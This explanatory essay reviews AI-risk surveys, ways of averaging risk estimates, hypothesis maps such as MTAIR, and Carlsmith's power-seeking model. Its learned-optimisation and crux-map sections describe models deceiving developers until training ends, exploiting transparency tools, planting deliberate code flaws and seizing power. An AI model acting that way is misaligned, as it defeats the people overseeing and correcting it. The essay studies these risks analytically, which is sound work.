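That number depends partly on how the team drew the categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of the answers, which would rank first if the other categories stayed separate. Not all of these answers belong together, however, since a worry about alignment can concern an AI system that approves loans. Merging the misuse categories in the same way would produce a larger group, because nearly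 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is good evidence that existential risk isn't what most AI researchers think of first, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think it is.

About half of AI Impacts' respondents that December put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The two surveys reached different people, but they were similar enough kinds of people that most of the difference in results probably comes from one survey asking for a single top worry. Either figure could mislead readers if quoted alone, even accurately.

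In the London survey, answers also varied with beliefs about AGI. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who didn't think AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

### Do the questions exaggerate concern?

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts' questions. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Scientific American reported similar complaints about the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will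 one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

AI Impacts' results count against two of these objections as explanations for high estimates. The question that told people to assume such machines would exist produced the lowest mean of the four, and answers were higher when the question named loss of control as the mechanism. Van Erven may be right that vague questions are bad, but a more specific one might have produced more alarming headlines.

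The broader complaint is that just asking about extinction makes it seem a serious possibility. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should include the question. She also pointed out that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any that mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' estimates would directly test whether the order matters.

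Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering. Grace largely accepts this. She describes the forecasts as rough guesses and says they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys do support the conclusion that some are worried, whichever wording is used. They are much less useful for telling whether the probability is 5% or 15%.

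### Agreeable respondents and round numbers

If a tenth of respondents agree with whatever a survey puts to them and the rest are evenly divided, 55% will agree that AGI is inevitable and the same share will agree that it isn't. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, but the survey didn't include a reversed statement, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from this habit. Some of the experts in Field's survey who agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them may have done so for the same reason. Asking people to choose a point between two opposite views avoids the problem.

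Because people round their answers, the median tends to jump between 5% and 10%. This is why mentioning loss of control in the question doubled the median in AI Impacts' survey but raised the mean by only a fifth.

Very small probabilities are even harder to measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. For example, the institute surveyed college graduates about existential risks. One version listed unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". People who saw it put the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than people who gave ordinary percentages, a gap as large as that between 5% and about 1 in 20 million.

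Because the version changed two things at once, it doesn't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format had the larger effect. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

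Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% actually believe the risk is tiny, because a person who thinks it is one in a million would naturally round to 0% or 1%. Many of her respondents also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are strong arguments about the median, but the format could still matter a great deal for people near the bottom of the range. The 2020 survey of safety researchers listed options starting at 0.0001%, which may have lowered answers through a milder version of the same effect.

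### Which average?

Suppose five researchers have credences of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. Their mean is 27%, their median is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 16%.

To calculate it, convert each credence *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of people:

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The formula *G* ÷ (1 + *G*) converts the geometric mean of the odds, *G*, back to a probability. Here the odds are 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.429 and 9. Their product is about 0.000228, and its fifth root, *G*, is 0.187. The probability is therefore 0.187 ÷ 1.187, or 15.7%.

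The median is the right way to describe the group because one extreme answer barely affects it. But if the person who answered 30% changed their answer to 80%, the median would stay at 10%, and a minister would presumably want to know about that change.

Someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which should use the mean, 27%, as her own credence. Two-thirds of that figure comes from the person who said 90%, so she should use it only if she takes that person as seriously as the others.

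The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when the five have much the same evidence but judge it differently. Suppose they all learn something three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The geometric mean gives 36% whether each person updates before we average or we update the original average. The ordinary mean fails this test, giving 39% if the individuals update first and 53% if we update the average. The median also gives the same result both ways, 25%.

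No kind of average is appropriate when each person has separate evidence. If two doctors start at even odds on a diagnosis and each reaches 80% through an independent test, they should reach about 94% when they combine their results, but any average would stay at 80%. Alignment researchers mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is closer to shared than separate.

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so the analyst has to replace zeros with some small number, and the result depends heavily on which one. The geometric mean is also sensitive to rounding near zero. If the researcher who wrote 1% meant one in a million, the geometric mean of odds falls from 16% to 3%, while the ordinary mean stays at 27%.

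## How does a map of hypotheses and cruxes work?

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the claims behind the alignment debate in a single large diagram. The diagram is meant to help researchers find and discuss their disagreements, which an average of their risk estimates doesn't explain.

Earlier diagrams of AI risk showed how a catastrophe could happen. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), for example, uses fault trees, which engineers draw to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Its boxes stand for events and conditions that could lead to catastrophe. Cottier and Shah started instead from the claims that researchers dispute.

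### The 2019 diagram

The diagram includes 15 disputed hypotheses, written as questions. Other boxes represent scenarios, problems and approaches to research. An arrow from a hypothesis can be labeled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", sometimes with a reason beside it. "Defer" is for people who think the question is too confused to answer yet. Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows show evidence or loose relations, not logical proof, and that readers might reject the reasons given.

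Several of the hypotheses concern what the first AGI will be like. "Agentive AGI?" is about whether it will behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. Eric Drexler had proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected a growing collection of AI services, guided by people's goals, some of which could develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many.

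Other hypotheses concern the speed of progress. Cottier and Shah distinguished a sudden jump on the way to AGI, perhaps caused by a new algorithm, from a jump after AGI, when AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. Either would leave people less opportunity to correct mistakes. They thought support for the hypothesis of sudden progress had fallen a lot in the previous few years, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the field.

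The map leaves out some important premises because safety researchers seemed to agree on them. One is orthogonality, the claim that an AI system can be highly capable whatever its goals are. Another is that no simple rule captures everything people value. A third, Goodhart's Curse, is that a system optimising hard for an imperfect measure tends to find cases where the measure differs from the real goal. The last is that people will use AI where mistakes could be catastrophic.

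These omissions keep the diagram readable, but they limit it to disagreements within one community. For example, a philosopher might reject orthogonality because she believes that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is right, and the diagram has no box for that objection.

### From a hypothesis to a research agenda

Suppose a reader starts at "Agentive AGI?" and answers yes. The next question is whether a catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to see coming. A goal-directed system might find a way around every safeguard, or behave well until it no longer needs people's trust. If she thinks failure would be that hard to foresee, she can't rely on trial and error, because people might not recover from the first serious error. She will want something close to a proof that the system is aligned before anyone uses it. If she also thinks such a proof requires a much deeper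 understanding of intelligence, she arrives at foundational research, which tries to clear up basic confusions about agents and goals. Cottier and Shah associate the worry about hidden failure mostly with MIRI.

Drexler disagrees with the claim in the first box on this path. If advanced AI consists of many limited services, people are more likely to be able to notice and correct problems as they arise. A MIRI researcher could accept that these services will come first and still expect someone to build an agent, because agents are more efficient. They would then disagree about how much better an agent would perform than a collection of services, which is easier to study than whether foundational research is worthwhile.

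A reader can also leave the path later. Paul Christiano has argued that a sufficiently corrigible system, one that helps its overseers correct it, will tend to become more corrigible over time. Someone who agrees can accept that AGI will be an agent and still hope to fix small errors in its goals by experiment. This hope also depends on gradual progress, since a sudden jump would leave no time for repeated attempts.

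### How MTAIR extended the map

In 2021 a larger team, including Cottier, began publishing *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts that extended the 2019 map. The team built its map by reviewing the literature and engaging with experts, according to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The team also built software that could attach probabilities to the claims.

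The map was too big for one page, so the team divided it into modules. Many of them concern high-level machine intelligence, which the team defined as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. The team avoided the term "AGI" because people often think it carries assumptions that not everyone accepts.

| Part of the map | Main question | What it helps determine |
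|---|---|---|
| Analogies | What do cases such as human evolution suggest about AI? | When advanced AI arrives and how fast it improves |
| Paths to advanced AI | Which methods will work, and when? | Whether training could produce unintended goals |
| Speed of progress | Will AI improve suddenly or gradually? | Whether people have time to correct mistakes |
| Learned optimisation | Will training produce a system with the wrong goals? | Whether people can correct the system |
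| Safety research | Will any research agenda succeed? | Whether the system is aligned or correctable |
| Failure modes | How could things go wrong? | The final outcomes |

Each part contains its own smaller map. *Paths to High Level Machine Intelligence*, for example, estimates timelines by examining specific routes (such as deep learning or copying a human brain in software), drawing analogies with other developments, and extrapolating progress in areas of AI.

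The branches meet at misaligned AI, which requires that the AI is built, that nobody has aligned it in advance, and that people can't correct it afterwards. Fast progress mainly reduces the chance of correcting it, so someone who expects fast progress has more reason to work on aligning AI at the first attempt, even if that is harder.

*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence* divides the outcomes into two groups. In one, a single project or coalition becomes powerful enough to overcome all opposition, which leads to catastrophe if its AI or the people directing it have the wrong goals. The map therefore includes some misuse, which Cottier and Shah had left out. In the other group, nobody gains such an advantage, and people lose control to many AI systems. In one version of this, the systems are obedient, but competition between the people using them destroys most of what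 those people value.

The team also tried to make vague claims more precise. It assumed that a project producing more than half of the world's economic output would have taken over most of the world. If a project starts with 0.1% of output and doubles every three months while the rest of the economy doesn't grow, it would need about ten doublings, or two and a half years, to reach half. A project only six months ahead of its rivals therefore couldn't take over by growth alone. But as the team pointed out, Hitler took over Germany without owning half of its economy. With these assumptions stated, a critic can say whether she disputes the growth rate, the length of the lead or the idea that power requires wealth.

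### Learned optimisation, step by step

One of MTAIR's modules comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training is a search for a model that scores well, and the paper analyses what happens when the resulting model is itself an optimizer. Such a model is called a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

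*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a system trained to find its way out of mazes. If every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit, the system may learn to search for red doors. In a maze with a green exit, such a system will search just as skilfully, but for red doors instead of the exit.

In MTAIR's map, a dangerous failure of this kind requires four conditions, each assuming the ones before it:

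1. The advanced AI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer acts as intended in training, but its goal leads it astray elsewhere.
3. The difference is large enough to be unsafe.
4. People fail to stop the system's deployment.

Whether a mesa-optimizer appears depends partly on how developers build the AI. Deep learning involves the kind of search that can produce one, but copying a human brain doesn't. A model that can search for solutions may also handle new situations better than one with finely tuned rules, so a general training task such as predicting the next word might favour the model that searches. The team also used analogies as evidence, such as evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though people pursue many other things.

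The second condition has only two inputs because the team found little debate about it. Learning exactly the right goal is only one of many ways an AI can do well in training.

The third is more contentious. A mesa-optimizer's goal might be odd but harmless, or the system might be corrigible enough for people to fix it. The greater worry is deception, which the team explained by comparing AI systems to three employees in a trial period. One works hard because he values hard work. Another wants to be whatever the company considers a perfect employee, and copies successful colleagues to learn what that is. The third wants a salary for little effort, so he works hard only until he gets a permanent job. A manager who sees only the trial period can't tell them apart, and researchers who see a model only during training have the same problem.

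To deceive its developers in this way, a system would have to care about what happens later and understand that training will end. One argument for expecting deception is that almost any goal could give a system a reason to deceive, while a corrigible system must aim at one particular thing, what its developers want. An argument against is that a deceptive system might find it hard to stop training from changing its goal.

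The last condition depends on whether people both know that the system is unsafe and coordinate to stop it. Failing at either is enough for disaster. Transparency research might help them notice the danger, but a deceptive system could exploit weaknesses in the tools, so the team allowed for the possibility that the research makes detection worse.

Two optimists can use this map to see that their reasons differ. One may doubt that training produces mesa-optimizers, while the other expects them but trusts companies to stop in time. Evidence of search inside a model would worry the first much more than the second, who would worry more about a company that ignored a warning.

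### How to draw a crux map

Mapmakers can gather claims from published arguments, interviews or workshops. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, proposed workshops for mapping routes to AGI. Before asking for any probabilities, the MTAIR team planned to have experts sort cards with terms from AI safety into groups and explain their choices, as described in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. A small map could combine these ideas:

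1. Write down the decision or conclusion in dispute.
2. Have each person sort the main terms into groups, to find out whether they use the same words for different things.
3. Turn the claims each person relies on into questions that both sides understand.
4. Move the questions everyone answers in the same way to a list of shared assumptions.
5. Connect two questions if the answer to one would affect someone's answer to the other, and mark claims that an argument needs together.
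6. Ask each person to trace their own argument and add whatever is missing.

Suppose Farah and Gil work at a company where an AI model writes most of the code and people review it. Farah wants a copy of the model to take over the reviews, while Gil wants to keep the human reviewers. When they sort the cards, Farah puts "hidden backdoor" with "bug", but Gil puts it in a separate pile called "sabotage". Both had talked about "flaws", but Farah meant accidental ones and Gil meant ones the model might plant deliberately.

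| Question | Farah | Gil |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model catch more honest mistakes than people do? | Yes | Yes |
| Might the model plant a flaw deliberately? | Defer | Yes |
| Would a copy of the model let that flaw through? | Yes | Yes |
| Would human reviewers catch it? | No | Yes |

They agree that the model is better at catching honest mistakes and that a copy would miss sabotage, so those claims become shared assumptions. Gil's argument also requires that sabotage is possible and that people can catch it. Farah won't say whether sabotage is possible until someone explains what "deliberately" means for a model. But the company can test whether people would catch sabotage, so it hides 50 flaws in old code and counts how many the reviewers find.

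If the reviewers find two, Gil loses his reason for keeping them. He may then argue that the company shouldn't use the model's code at all, and he and Farah would have to add that option, which neither had considered. If the reviewers find 40, Farah still has to decide whether the chance of sabotage justifies their salaries, and the map doesn't show how likely sabotage is or how much it would cost.

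### What maps leave out

Larger maps lack weights too, so two researchers can give the same answers throughout the 2019 diagram and still assign very different probabilities to catastrophe. The MTAIR team admitted that it had modeled failure modes in a more binary way than it thought justified, and that it had ignored worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others aren't.

A missing arrow is also ambiguous, because a reader can't tell whether the mapmakers rejected the connection, overlooked it or left it out to save space. In the comments on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, one reader asked why "Agentive AGI?" didn't point to a box about failing to give AI the intended goal. One of the mapmakers replied that the connection might make sense but wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". Another reader expected an arrow from AI services to correcting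 course through feedback, since better tools should help people fix mistakes.

Because a map covers only its chosen subject, it can leave out even a mapmaker's own reasons for his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held nine days before the diagram he helped make appeared, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI won't cause human extinction by working against people, even without further help from people focused on the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual development would let people correct AI systems and that researchers would actually fix safety problems. The diagram covers gradual development but not how careful researchers will be. A reader pointed out this gap and thought many people at MIRI would disagree with Shah about researchers' care. One of the mapmakers agreed that this was a real crux.

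A map's vocabulary can also exclude people. Researchers define "mesa-optimizer" in different ways, and those who aren't already worried may be unable to answer a question about one. The MTAIR team recognised that asking anyway would bias its results. The team also considered objections to Hubinger and colleagues' paper but didn't represent them explicitly in the module, so a critic who rejects the paper's whole approach can only answer "no" to questions based on it. Card sorting would help if the mapmakers were willing to redraw the map afterwards, but the team hadn't worked out how to summarise the results.

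*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that people disagree about both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the important numbers, and that existing approaches usually handle this through narrative or by exploring several scenarios. A map at least shows one structure clearly enough for people to criticise it.

### How well have the maps aged?

Some of the 2019 questions now look dated. The argument for AI services started from the observation that AI systems lacked broad abilities and didn't pursue long-term goals across different subjects. A single language model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss medicine, so the observation about broad abilities no longer holds. This also weakens the case that specialised modules would outperform an integrated system, although developers still combine models with separate tools.

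Companies now build and sell agents, which largely settles whether there is an incentive to build them. It doesn't settle "Agentive AGI?", because a system that completes a programming task and stops isn't necessarily an agent with unlimited goals. Progress since 2019 makes it more plausible that current machine learning can scale to AGI, but most of the academics and industry researchers in Field's survey remained doubtful. Nobody can yet observe whether progress would jump after AGI.

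Keeping a map current takes a lot of work. In October 2021, a reader who had begun rebuilding the diagram in software for assigning probabilities asked whether anyone still used the 2019 version and whether there was a newer one. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* later criticized existing maps of alignment research as mostly too old to guide anyone. When the MTAIR team published its posts, it was still working on the module about whether advanced AI would be agent-like, the first fork in the path above. It had tried its card-sorting method internally but not with outside experts.

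MTAIR's summary report came out in 2022, and Sammy Martin, one of the team, now describes himself as a former member. A successor, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aims to automate the work, and its *Preface* calls MTAIR's approach "arduously manual". *Arguments Map*, a personal project from 2026, collects arguments about AI risk with their assumptions and sources so that readers can find where they stand. Its creator wants the map to be as unbiased as possible but also says it is "utterly ridiculous" not to consider AI a threat, so sceptics will want to check how the map presents their arguments.

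### Has a map changed anyone's mind?

Cottier and Shah published their diagram without testing whether it helped people resolve disagreements. The MTAIR team hoped its work would inform decisions, but listed as an open question whether its interviews with experts would be informative. The readers who found missing arrows and cruxes show that a map can improve a discussion, but this is much weaker evidence than a change of mind would be. Knowing the arguments does not always help with decisions either. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* describes how its writer had read about alignment for years and felt he should have a good map of the field, but was frustrated by how little advice he could get from it.

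A map may be successful even if it changes no one's mind, as long as two people learn from it what they disagree about. A researcher could test this by pairing alignment researchers with opposed views, then having half of the pairs use a map and the other half have an ordinary conversation of the same length. Each person would then write down their partner's main reason for their view, and the partner would judge whether it was right. The researcher could also ask everyone for their credences before the exercise and six months later, to see whether understanding the disagreement had reduced it.

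## How do risk models turn disagreement into numbers?

Unlike a hypothesis map, a risk model includes a probability for every step. Most later work starts from the model in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it at the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate how likely misaligned AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would gain them. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Here are his six premises, with his credence in each:

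1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
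5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. The probability that all six are true is therefore the product:

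0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about premise 3. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will encounter, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but doubted that every developer would be careful or that countries would coordinate.

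In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Certainty about premise 1 alone would have raised the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about premise 2 as well would have raised it to 9.9%. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four premises, or about disasters that don't fit the chain.

He had warned that the original figure was unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Using low guesses for every premise gave an overall estimate of about 1%, while high guesses gave about 40%. He also left out the risk of people misusing AI.

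### Where do other forecasters disagree with him?

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its premises. The MTAIR team put these into a calculator, described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*. They built it in Analytica, software that represents a model as a diagram of linked quantities. A user can set the probability of each premise with a slider or choose a reviewer's answers, and the calculator multiplies the probabilities. It covers only Carlsmith's chain of premises, not all of MTAIR's much larger map.

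The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15%, but their totals varied widely. A few had no total because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith had divided the problem. The reviewers' answers on whether APS systems would be feasible in time were spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%, but they mostly agreed that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also put the premises to superforecasters. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

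| Premise (shortened) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
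| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's first three premises are that developers will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find it hard to make them safe. The superforecasters thought this combination twice as likely as he did, but they were far more confident that people would prevent the worst consequences.

Premise 5 accounts for most of the difference. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's number for it, their product would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. Adopting his number for premise 4 or premise 6 instead would raise it only to about 0.5%. The academics in Field's survey were similarly confident that people could switch off a misbehaving AI.

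Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a question of philosophy, on which a good forecasting record carries less authority. Even without premise 6, the superforecasters' estimate is about a tenth of his. He lowered his own estimate only slightly, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. The superforecasters also gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. These answers are hard to reconcile, since the definitions may not differ enough to justify the gap.

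### Why the order of averaging matters

The superforecasters' overall probability for the chain was 1%, five times the 0.2% in the table. The 0.2% comes from multiplying the group's median probabilities for each premise, and this product may differ from the median of the individuals' overall probabilities.

The same problem affects ordinary averages. Suppose two equal camps consider a three-step argument. One camp gives each step a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each step 0.3. Multiplying the steps gives 0.729 for the first camp and 0.027 for the second, which average 0.38. If we average the camps' probabilities for each step first, every step becomes 0.6, and the product is only 0.22.

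The answers differ because people who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about the others. For two steps with probabilities *x* and *y*,

average of *xy* = (average of *x*) × (average of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

The covariance is positive when people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other. For any two steps in the example, the average of people's products (0.45) equals the product of the step averages (0.36) plus the covariance (0.09). Averaging each step first leaves out the 0.09 and describes a hypothetical person who gives a middling answer at every step. To find out how large a group thinks the overall risk is, we should multiply each person's answers together before averaging across people. The step averages are still useful for finding where people disagree.

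The software in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* can fit a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise and multiply the six curves as if they were independent. The result implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, although the reviewers' actual median was 9.15%. This gap probably arises because treating the curves as independent loses the connections between each reviewer's answers. It combines one reviewer's optimism about timelines with another's pessimism about alignment, producing many sets of views that no reviewer held.

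### Does uncertainty make catastrophe less likely?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates deliberately mixed different people's answers. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, entered the essay in a 2022 contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. He had searched two forums for AI risk models with explicit steps and probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that gave new numbers for its steps.

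He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that AGI is invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases where people order an AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times.

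Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down, to get his headline estimate of 1.6%.

Low results are common because one low answer is enough to make the product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a step at 100% can't raise it. If a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is 12.5%. If each step's true probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the mean risk is still 12.5%, but the median falls to 4.5%.

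When the MTAIR team added uncertainty to Carlsmith's original numbers, the median likewise fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The team also pointed out that the effect reverses if the model describes survival instead of catastrophe. If *survival* requires the three uncertain steps in the small example, the mean risk of catastrophe is 87.5% and the median is 95.5%. Adding uncertainty can therefore lower or raise the median risk depending on how the model is framed, which is a good reason not to use the median as the probability of catastrophe.

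Bates borrowed his method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if our galaxy should contain many civilisations. The method suits that puzzle better than it suits catastrophic risk. The probability that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy depends on how many of the simulated galaxies are empty, however crowded the rest are. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe, however, has to count the high-risk worlds in full.

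A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, made the same point with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to refuse the bet. Using the ordinary mean, the commenter put the risk from Bates's simulations at 9.65% instead of 1.6%.

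Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the 18.7%. The mean product of independent random picks should equal the product of the simple averages, so Bates probably used a different average for his survey answers. If so, part of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching averages rather than from accounting for uncertainty.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution. If the risk could be either very low or very high, a funder should prepare for both and pay for research that would show which is true. The commenter doubted that a distribution of probabilities is useful by itself. A 10% risk could mean an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Whether this difference should matter to a funder depends on what the funder can change.

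The method's most serious weakness, which Bates admitted himself, is that it is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", because it assumes that the answers to different questions are independent. If we applied it to the two camps above, three-quarters of the results would combine steps from both camps and match nobody's view. The spread of his results also comes from disagreement between respondents, which isn't the same as the range of worlds we might live in.

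His survey is more useful for locating disagreement. The self-described experts gave a 76% probability to the step where AI's power grows until it disempowers humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. This was the only large difference between the groups, and the same step divided Carlsmith from the superforecasters.

### Do more steps push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls one danger of these models the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose an argument has ten steps that should each be assigned a probability of 99%. The conclusion then has a probability of about 90%. But someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for any claim about the future, and so gives each step 90%, will get only about 35%. Splitting the argument into more steps would lower their result further.

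People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone answering Carlsmith's fifth premise should picture a world where people ignored or mishandled many warnings and AI systems have just caused a trillion dollars of damage. If she pictures today's world instead, her answer will probably be too low. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seemed far too high.

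Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but says a short argument can also mislead by hiding how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. In a reply on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that the danger of bias is no reason to stop breaking claims into parts.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. He also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. The agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

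Bates's survey gives a slightly better test because respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but they are modest, and the order of averaging and multiplying could have caused some of the difference. A proper experiment would randomly assign forecasters to answer one, three or ten questions about the same outcome.

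A chain's estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to disaster. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith concedes that his estimate is a lower bound for this reason, but he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises.

Nate Soares of MIRI objects more fundamentally that disaster is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it. In his view, many groups are trying to build AGI and any of them could cause a catastrophe, so someone has to build an aligned system and quickly use it to end the danger. If survival requires three things that are each 70% likely, the risk is about 66%. Eli Lifland similarly complains in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing is about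 avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. A world could get to 2070 without a disaster and still be in great danger.

The MTAIR team replies that humanity dealt with earlier threats without first making itself completely safe. A list of things that must go right can leave out cases where people muddle through, just as Carlsmith's list can leave out some disasters. The team would prefer to build both kinds of model and compare them. That seems right, because the choice between them depends on whether people will correct dangerous AI without an advance plan.

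Defenders of explicit steps can point out that readers quickly found specific faults in these, which they couldn't have done if a forecaster had given only a single number. At a workshop on MTAIR's model, participants thought the trillion dollars of damage didn't fit well with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain control through manipulation and economic pressure. They also noticed that even if premise 3 is true, some APS systems could be aligned and might help defend people against the others.

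### How a Bayesian network adds other routes

A Bayesian network can include several routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain is a simple case with only one path to catastrophe, so it needs only six probabilities. A network of six yes-or-no claims, each depending on all the earlier ones, needs 63.

A network with three claims is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose Hana thinks AI progress has a 30% chance of being sudden and a 70% chance of being gradual. She puts the chance of a visible accident that frightens developers at 20% if progress is sudden and 70% if it is gradual. The chance of catastrophe depends on both the speed of progress and whether such an accident happens.

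| Progress | Visible accident? | Chance of this combination | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Sudden | No | 24% | 50% | 12.0% |
| Gradual | Yes | 49% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Gradual | No | 21% | 20% | 4.2% |

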